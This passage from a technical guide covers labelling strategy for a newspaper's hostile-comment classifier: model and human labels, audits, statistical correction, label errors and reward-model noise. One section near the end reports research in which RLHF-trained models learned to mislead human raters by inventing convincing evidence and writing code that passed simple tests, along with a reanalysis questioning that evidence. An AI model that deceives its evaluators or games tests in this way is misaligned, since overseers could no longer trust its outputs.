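Hakimi and colleagues say that the advantage of model labels depended on asking two questions. This is clearest with 3,800 labels, where GPT-5.2's labels from a single question did worse than human labels on all four classifiers. With 25,000, they did better than human labels on three of the four. Asking two questions mainly reduced false alarms, and raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the human majority from 77% to 84%. It may have helped people too. Ten other workers who answered a single question in a pilot had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, whereas the six who answered two questions had a Krippendorff's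 alpha of 0.43 to 0.49.

GPT-5.2 still labeled too many comments as hostile. On the same 5,000 comments, it marked 28.1% as hostile and people marked 22.8%. Its rate across the pool (21.8%) is almost identical to the human rate in the evaluation set (21.7%), but these two rates aren't directly comparable because the evaluation set deliberately included extra comments that seemed hostile.

Classifiers trained on model labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.9. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A newspaper that sends only low-confidence comments to an editor would therefore miss more of the errors. Some of this difference could come from the amount of training data, since the classifiers were trained on 25,000 model labels or 3,800 human ones.

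The experiment covered one task in one language and only simulated active learning. GPT-5.2's answers to the single question also influenced which comments people labelled. The standard throughout was the crowd's majority vote, which can be wrong. An expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them, which suggests the standard was decent. The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on only 76%, and in 26 of the 29 disagreements Qwen3.5 had marked the comment as hostile and the expert had not.

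The newspaper could skip the classifier and have a language model judge every new comment, but that costs more. In *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (Zhang and Takada, 2025), small classifiers trained on GPT-4o's labels achieved over 93% of GPT-4o's performance with about 6% of the time and money.

### Checking a sample

The simplest way to combine people and a model is to let the model label everything and have people check a random sample. People should label the sample without seeing the model's answers, which could influence theirs.

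When a category is rare, false alarms and misses need separate checks. Suppose the model marks 30,000 of the newspaper's million comments as hostile. People check 200 of these and agree on 130, so about 19,500 of the 30,000 are hostile. They also check 600 of the comments marked harmless and find three hostile ones. That suggests the model missed about 4,850 hostile comments and found 80% of the total. But because this estimate rests on only three misses, the true share found could be from 58% to 95%.

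A second model is a poor substitute for this check. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared models' labels for YouTube replies with manual ones. On the harder 80% of replies, the models' labels agreed more with each other than with the manual labels, which suggests that the models make some of the same mistakes. Models with higher F1 scores weren't less biased.

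### Sending uncertain items to people

A model can also label the easy items and leave the rest to people. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask people to correct only the images for which vision-language models' labels show discrepancies. This saves labour, but nobody checks the images that the models mislabel in the same way.

*CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides after each round whether a large language model, a small trained model or people should label next. The system measures each annotator's accuracy on hidden gold items, keeps a running probability for every label, and tracks costs. It gives people a varied selection of the items whose labels have the lowest confidence.

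In a test on sorting disaster-related posts, GPT-4o mini first labelled every post and got 76.9% right. After 11 rounds, accuracy was 89.4%. People labelled 5% of the posts in each of three rounds, and accuracy rose by 2.7 to 2.9 percentage points each time. If their answers were right, the system was good at finding its own mistakes, since more than half of the posts it sent them had wrong labels, compared with 14% to 21% of the whole dataset at those points. Human labelling accounted for $8.10 of the $12.43 cost and about two-thirds of the improvement after the first round. Ordinary entropy selection with the same share of human labels reached 88.2%, so the more elaborate scheduling added little on this task, though it added more on others.

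CrowdAgent doesn't promise a particular error rate. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, set two cut-offs on an uncertainty score. A cheap model labels items below the lower cut-off, a slower reasoning model labels those in between, and people label the rest. To choose the cut-offs, people first label a random calibration sample of $m$ items. In the simplest case, a pair of cut-offs is acceptable if

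$$\hat{R}+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{m}}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of final labels that would be wrong and $\epsilon$ is the highest error rate the buyer will accept. The software picks the cheapest acceptable pair. With 500 comments and a limit of 5%, a pair that leaves 15 wrong labels passes, because the left side is 4.3%. A pair that leaves 20 fails at 5.4%. The true error rate should then stay below the limit with about 95% probability.

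On a set of mathematics problems, this method cost 78.5% less than having people label everything and kept errors below 5%. The guarantee assumes that people are always right and that new items resemble the calibration sample. It also covers only the average error over all items, so the newspaper should set a separate limit for missed hostile comments, as with the screening test.

All of this depends on the uncertainty score, which needs checking on every new task. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On a typical task, Jev was at least 90% confident about 38% of items and got about 82% of those right. Passing its less confident items to a large language model matched or beat using the large model alone, at a quarter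 to half of the cost. But on judging empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev was right on only 38% of the items it was confident about, which is roughly chance level.

### Correcting the total

Sometimes the newspaper only needs a total, such as the share of comments that are hostile. It can then use a small human sample to correct the model's errors on average, without knowing which labels are wrong. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic estimate as

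$$\hat{\theta}=\hat{p}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share that the model marks as hostile, and $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the model's and the person's labels for item $j$ in the human sample, with 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless.

Suppose the model marks 3.5% of a million comments as hostile. People label another 1,000 random comments and mark 30 as hostile. The model marks 40 of the same 1,000, including 26 of the 30, so it has 14 false alarms and 4 misses. In this sample, it overstates the rate by 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point. Subtracting that from 3.5% gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%.

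*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every model label by a weight $\lambda$. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.65.

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 3.5% | 3.46% to 3.54%, ignoring the model's errors |
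| Human labels alone | 3.0% | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| Corrected, $\lambda=1$ | 2.5% | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| Corrected, $\lambda=0.65$ | 2.7% | 2.0% to 3.4% |

The last estimate is as precise as one from about 2,200 human labels. Without the weight ($\lambda=1$), the correction can make an estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. This would have happened here if the model had made 40 mistakes in the sample instead of 18.

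The comments that people label have to be drawn at random, or at least with known probabilities. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the correction is valid because of how the sample was drawn, not because of any assumption about the model's mistakes. Comments chosen because the model was unsure about them would give the wrong correction. The method also leaves individual labels unchanged, so it doesn't help with training a classifier or deciding which comments to delete.

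Correction matters most when the newspaper compares groups, because the model's error rate may differ between them. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, people marked 23.3% of the comments on the far-right AfD's account as hostile, and 24.3% of those on the centre-right CDU/CSU's. GPT-5.2 marked 28.1% and 31.7%, and Qwen3.5 marked 36.5% and 41.7%. An ordinary significance test finds a difference between the parties in both models' labels but not in the human labels.

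*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and the wording of the prompt explained very little of that risk.

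Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10% when they used only 100 human labels, and 30% to 40% when they added uncorrected model labels. Statistical correction reduced false positives to the intended level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A corrected result that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

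High agreement with the majority isn't enough to justify replacing a person, because there is no obvious pass mark. If people often disagree with the majority themselves, 80% agreement may be excellent. The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares the model with individual people instead:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
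2. Set one person aside. For each item, count how many of the others agree with that person and how many agree with the model.
3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person ($\rho^f$) and how often the person did at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
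5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Crowdworkers rarely all label the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws,

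$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}}-\alpha_{\text{human}}+0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})>0.$$

If agreement between people has an alpha of 0.43, as in the main round of the TikTok study, the model could lower alpha to about 0.37 and still pass the test. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. With the best of up to five prompting techniques for each pair, 95 passed, though trying several techniques gives a model more chances to pass by luck. On one image dataset with independent correct answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

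Passing the test shows only that a model can replace one of three people on a panel. If the newspaper replaces all three, nobody is left to outvote the model's systematic errors. Adding more models, as AURA does, won't fix errors that they share. A model can also pass by matching the largest group of annotators but not a smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. They also recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1.

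A model that fails can still supply useful training labels. By the rough formula in the section on budgets, 25,000 labels that are right 78% of the time are worth about 7,800 perfect ones, while 3,800 that are right 90% of the time are worth about 2,400. But the formula assumes random mistakes. If a model consistently marks calls for border controls as hostile, more labels will only reinforce that mistake in the classifier.

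### Where models still fail

No model passed Omar and colleagues' test on hate speech, persuasion, loneliness or expert ratings in Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. Disagreement among people can't explain all of these failures. On loneliness, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.90 among people, and replacing one person in three with the best model lowered it to 0.61.

Empathy was the worst task in Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison. All 19 large language models they tested scored below 0.32 in macro-F1, while random guessing scores 0.33. A much smaller model trained on human labels had scored 0.72 on the same task in an earlier study. The human labels must follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples, but the prompt didn't convey it. The best large models also trailed that small model on emotion (0.62 against 0.72) and, narrowly, on implicit hate (0.60 against 0.63).

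In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In an earlier study of difficult images on which the annotators and GPT-4o disagreed, the annotators accepted or added GPT-4o's label about half the time and were right the other half. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models do best together, and now show annotators a model's suggestions during a second pass, though they acknowledge that this may influence what people choose.

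Models can estimate a large group's opinion about as well as a very small survey can. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. One estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers. That still allows large errors. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a model that is always off by 25 percentage points is about as accurate as the average of four women's answers. Asking more women would soon give a better estimate, but asking the same model again wouldn't.

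Error grew as groups became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ on each comment. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people think.

Experts are also hard to replace. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compared models with specialists on five datasets from finance, law and biomedicine, and found that the models did notably worse even with the specialists' full guidelines. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. A newspaper that wants libel labels should run a replacement test against several lawyers, because matching crowdworkers would be weak evidence that a model can judge libel.

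### Spending the newspaper's human labels

The newspaper can afford 5,000 human labels. It could use 3,000 to get three answers each on 1,000 comments, half drawn at random from all comments and half from those that readers reported. Weights would correct for the larger share of reported comments in the sample. The editors can use half of each group to improve the prompt and set cut-offs. The other half should stay unseen until a final check, because a prompt tuned on particular comments will do better on them than on new ones.

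If the model does well enough, it can label another 25,000 comments for about $27 at GPT-5.2's price. The remaining 2,000 human labels should go mainly to comments where the trained classifier's label differs from the model's, plus a random sample of those where the two labels match. If the model fails the check on one kind of comment, such as sarcasm, people should label that kind and the model can still label the rest. Readers should still answer the descriptive survey.

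## Auditing the dataset and its effect on the trained model

Suppose crowdworkers, editors and a language model have labelled the newspaper's finished training set of 25,000 comments, 5,000 of them as hostile. Even if every earlier check went well, a software mistake can still corrupt labels that were right when people gave them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the model-scored preference dataset. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

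### An audit in six steps

1. Draw 200 comments at random from the finished dataset, in the form that the training software will read.
2. Have two editors label each comment without seeing the existing label or each other's answer. A third settles disagreements.
3. Count the labels that differ from the editors' and calculate the error rate with its interval.
4. Break the errors down by category, by annotator and by cause.
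5. Correct the wrong labels, then look for others with the same cause.
6. Record how the editors drew the sample, and keep the old label, the new label, the reason and the date for every change.

If 12 of the 200 labels are wrong, the estimate is 6%, and the 95% interval is

$$0.06\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{200}}=0.06\pm0.033,$$

or roughly 3% to 9%. The dataset therefore has somewhere between 700 and 2,300 wrong labels. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 2,200 comments.

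The error rate for each label is often more useful than the overall rate. Suppose the sample has 40 comments labeled "hostile", 8 of them wrongly, and 160 labeled "harmless", 4 of them wrongly. Then about 20% of the "hostile" labels are wrong (the interval is 10% to 35%), compared with 2.5% of the "harmless" ones (1% to 6%). The sample is far too small to judge individual annotators. Someone with two wrong labels out of ten could have a true error rate from 6% to 51%, so the editors should check more of that person's work before drawing conclusions.

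Asking the original annotators to confirm their answers is a poor substitute for step 2. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had just rejected.

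Auditors also make mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had a volunteer label images blind, including some whose true labels were known. Among the images with known labels, the volunteer missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels but rejected no correct ones. Guo used this result to correct one estimate of the error rate from 41% to 57%. The interval around the corrected estimate is wide, from 40% to 90%, because the correction is based on only 14 wrong labels. If the newspaper's editors missed the same share of wrong labels, its 6% error rate would become 8.4%.

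This audit suits prescriptive labels, not a descriptive survey.

### Why suspicious items give the wrong rate

Checking the labels that look most doubtful is a good way to find errors, but it can't show how common they are in the whole dataset. Guo used 66 image classifiers and a full human relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label.

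OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of 138 audited coding problems had material flaws. OpenAI chose those problems because one of its models couldn't solve them consistently, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limit. Its corrections came from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on, and it describes the overall error rate as unmeasured.

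A sample chosen by active learning has the same problem, and weighting by each comment's chance of selection can again correct for it. Suppose the newspaper audits 100 of the 2,500 most doubtful comments and 100 of the other 22,500, and finds 40 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw rate is 22%. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$0.1\times40\%+0.9\times4\%=7.6\%.$$

Active learning usually picks items in sequence, with chances that change after each pick. For this case, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give the $m$th of $M$ picks from $N$ items the weight

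$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ was the chance of picking that item at that point. Under random selection, every weight is 1. If the audit covers a small part of the dataset, an item that was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection counts for about a tenth as much. An occasional random pick gives every remaining item the chance of selection that these weights require. Farquhar and colleagues found that using the same weights to train neural networks can be useless or even harmful, so the newspaper should use them only for measurement.

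### Confident learning

The audit suggests that about 1,500 labels are wrong but finds only 12 of them. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*, uses a classifier to find likely candidates for the rest:

1. Split the dataset into parts. Predict each part's labels with a classifier trained on the other parts, so that no comment's own label influences its prediction.
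2. Set a threshold for each category. This is the average probability that the classifier gives the category among comments with that label, say 0.7 for "hostile" and 0.9 for "harmless".
3. Count a comment as confidently belonging to a category if its probability reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one, use the category with the highest probability.
4. Scale the counts so that each row adds up to the number of comments with that label.
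5. Take the total number of mismatches as the estimated number of errors. Select that many comments, starting with those where the given label's probability is furthest below the best alternative's.

The thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about one category than another. A comment labelled "hostile" to which the classifier gives an 80% chance of being harmless doesn't count as a mismatch, because 0.8 is below the usual confidence for harmless comments. Step 4 could give these results:

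| Given label | Confidently hostile | Confidently harmless | Scaled to all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (5,000) | 2,400 | 600 | 4,000 and 1,000 |
| Harmless (20,000) | 450 | 14,550 | 600 and 19,400 |

The estimate is 1,600 errors, or 6.4%. The newspaper can have people review those comments, or drop them and retrain. If it drops them, it should give the remaining comments more weight to make up for the loss. The table implies 4,600 truly hostile comments, of which 4,000 remain, so each remaining hostile comment gets a weight of 1.15.

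Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category. But annotators may mislabel sarcastic insults much more often than plain ones, and a classifier that has learned their mistake won't flag it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, didn't match the ones people recognised. Automatically removing flagged examples also discards unusual ones with correct labels, so it is safer to have people check the flagged examples first.

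### Wrong answers in benchmarks

Confident learning is best known for its use on test sets, whose labels researchers had often assumed were correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged item or, in the largest datasets, each item in a random sample of those flagged. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the given label.

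On average, workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors. The average error rate was therefore at least 3.3%, and possibly higher because nobody checked the items that weren't flagged. The minimum ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw's sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, about half the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled every image. The two audits define an error differently, but confident learning probably missed many errors.

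Later audits use language models more, often as a first filter. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers then reviewed each one, forming their own view before seeing the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, and a separate review that relied more on AI agents found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

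Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for mislabelled questions using only a record of which models matched the answer key on each question. They fit two curves to each question, one on the assumption that an extremely able model would always match the key and one on the assumption that it never would. If the second curve fits better, stronger models tend to match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they report that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled, but GPT-5.4 made that judgement. If strong models share a misconception, the method could flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 could wrongly agree that it is an error.

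Other evidence shows why people should check what models flag. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a model to flag 279 of 1,047 labels as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of only about 60%. In a sample from another image benchmark, Guo's pair of model judges found just one of the wrong labels that the volunteer had found. Models are cheap, however. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit of 50 complex tasks by five models for under $15, though experts still have to review the findings.

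Corrections can change scores a lot, depending on how the auditor makes them. When Guo added the classes found by relabelling to ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he also removed the original wrong answers and left out images with no valid class, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model had also been getting credit for wrong answers. The models' rankings changed little. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, reports gains of 7 to 10 points after experts verified 668 items and repaired 1,143. Two experts independently repaired each flawed item before a final decision, a process that would suit the newspaper's hardest cases.

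### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Random mistakes mainly reduce a classifier's confidence. Suppose a comment should get the label "hostile" with probability $p$, and annotators flip a share $e$ of all labels at random. It then gets that label with probability

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e.$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 0.9 probability of a positive label becomes 0.74, and a 0.6 probability becomes 0.56. Both are still above one half, so with enough data the classifier will make the same decisions as it would with clean labels. With little data, it may fit the noise.

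One-sided labeling mistakes change the classifier's decisions. If annotators miss 30% of hostile comments but never flag harmless ones, a comment that should score 0.6 for hostility will score 0.42, and the classifier will let it through. The newspaper could correct for this by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, provided the misses are spread evenly across hostile comments. If the misses are all sarcastic insults, the classifier will learn that sarcasm is harmless, and no single threshold will fix that.

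Real datasets contain plenty of these systematic errors. In the 2021 benchmark study, Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had learned the labelling mistakes. Correcting ImageNet didn't change the ranking of models, but the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by 6%. So if the newspaper chooses its classifier using test labels with the same mistakes as the training labels, it may pick the one that best reproduces those mistakes.

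### What they do to a reward model

Preference data is much noisier. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset, are noisy. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test portion and found 191 errors according to one model, 118 confirmed by at least two models and 38 confirmed by all three. The number of errors therefore depends heavily on the judge and on whether an ordinary difference of opinion counts as an error.

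Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of the pairs. With 10% of pairs swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of pairs were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

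The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy can fail to reveal the harm from label errors. If one answer leads by three points, 95% of people should prefer it. Swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers its share of the labels to 77%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.2 points. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change, but a chatbot trained on these scores gets a weaker signal.

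Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than picking at random. Every reward model still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The original labels are noisy too, so the scores from the model trained on them are a far from perfect measure of answer quality.

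Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. This is a concern because people mislabel close pairs most often, and some active learning methods seek those pairs out.

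Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is than another. Without added noise, the average score on a standard benchmark was 0.843. Shifting the grades systematically left it between 0.808 and 0.846, while randomizing half of them lowered it to 0.757. A consistent shift probably preserves most of the information about which answer is better, unlike a systematic preference for long answers.

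### What raters reward by mistake

People judging answers quickly tend to approve of flawed ones that sound assertive, agree with the user or are long, according to earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). A reward model can learn the same biases. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, because the reward model had nothing else to learn from the labels and relied more on length.

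Training on such approval could teach a chatbot to be convincing instead of right. Wen and colleagues tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After training with reinforcement learning, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose:

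| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

However, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis, found serious problems with the training. The reward models were not given the passage, which they needed to assess whether an answer was right. The software had also cut the passages so short that the chatbot lacked necessary information in 86% to 88% of cases. In the programming task, it cut short about a third of the problems. The reanalysis gave the full passage to both the reward model and the chatbot,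 and used a newer chatbot that could process it. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the chatbot no longer gained reward by giving worse answers.

The reanalysis repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. It found that the newer chatbot didn't show the effect even with shortened passages, though that chatbot learned little. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about normal training. It does show what can happen when the source of reward can't check the facts, as an annotator can't when judging the newspaper's chatbot without seeing the article.

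### Helping raters

There is better evidence that practice reduces judges' mistakes than that more time does. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, but their programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, people recruited through Prolific checked facts in chatbot answers. Their unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one.

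Agreement was higher with experts and with narrower questions in the studies described earlier, Google's on unsafe ads and the one on TikTok comments. Neither study shows how much using experts or narrowing the questions improves labelers' accuracy.

The most detailed measurements are of model-written help. Jain and colleagues built a model that searches the web and judges whether a sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. People did better on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, so using their votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

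They then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly helped was showing search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict. It raised the average person's accuracy from about 69% to 73%. When people saw the reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time if the model was right, but did worse than unassisted people if it was wrong.

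Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence and a majority vote. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because the assisted group could include people from earlier rounds. Once raters had more experience, unassisted votes combined with the model's reached 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

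Critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out mistakes in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. The newspaper should show its annotators the relevant passages from the article and hide any model's verdict, at least until they have answered. It should also keep an unassisted group for comparison, so it can tell when the assistance stops improving the labels.

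### When to stop buying labels

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) gives the basic rule, which is to stop buying labels when their expected benefit is worth less than their cost. Suppose the classifier will judge 240,000 comments over the next year and each mistake costs 50 cents of an editor's time. Raising accuracy by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 240 mistakes and save $120. If another 1,000 labels cost $100, they are worth buying when they are expected to raise accuracy by more than about 0.08 points.

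Such a small gain is hard to measure. With 1,000 test comments and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about two points either way, so the newspaper has to estimate the next gain from the whole learning curve. If the last three rounds added 2, 1 and 0.5 points, the next may add about 0.25.

Some stopping rules don't need a test set. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, lists several signals, such as low entropy across the pool, predictions that stop changing between rounds, or predictions that hardly differ between models. These are useful signs that the classifier is learning little from new labels, but predictions also stabilize when the classifier is confidently wrong. *Hitting the Target* (2021), a large comparison of stopping rules, concludes that none is best for every application, because each project values accuracy and labels differently.

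Repairing old labels may also help the newspaper more than buying new ones. Having three workers check the 1,600 labels that confident learning flagged would cost $480. If half are real errors and the workers correct them all, the error rate falls from 6.4% to 3.2%, which is worth about 2,900 perfect labels by the rough formula from the section on budgets. The same $480 would buy 4,800 new labels, worth about 3,100 perfect ones if they are 90% accurate. The two options are about equal if the errors are random, but repair is better if the errors are mostly on sarcastic insults, because new labels from the same workers would repeat the mistake.

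In practice, the newspaper could use these rules:

- Stop buying training labels when the learning curve predicts a gain worth less than the next batch, and a fresh random sample reveals no new kind of mistake.
- If one category or one kind of comment causes most of the errors, fix the guideline and repair those labels before buying any more.
- Stop auditing when a larger sample wouldn't change the decision. With an interval of 3% to 9%, 200 comments are enough if the newspaper can accept 15% errors, but not if its limit is 5%.
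- Keep some money for a new random sample every few months, since readers will find new ways to insult each other.
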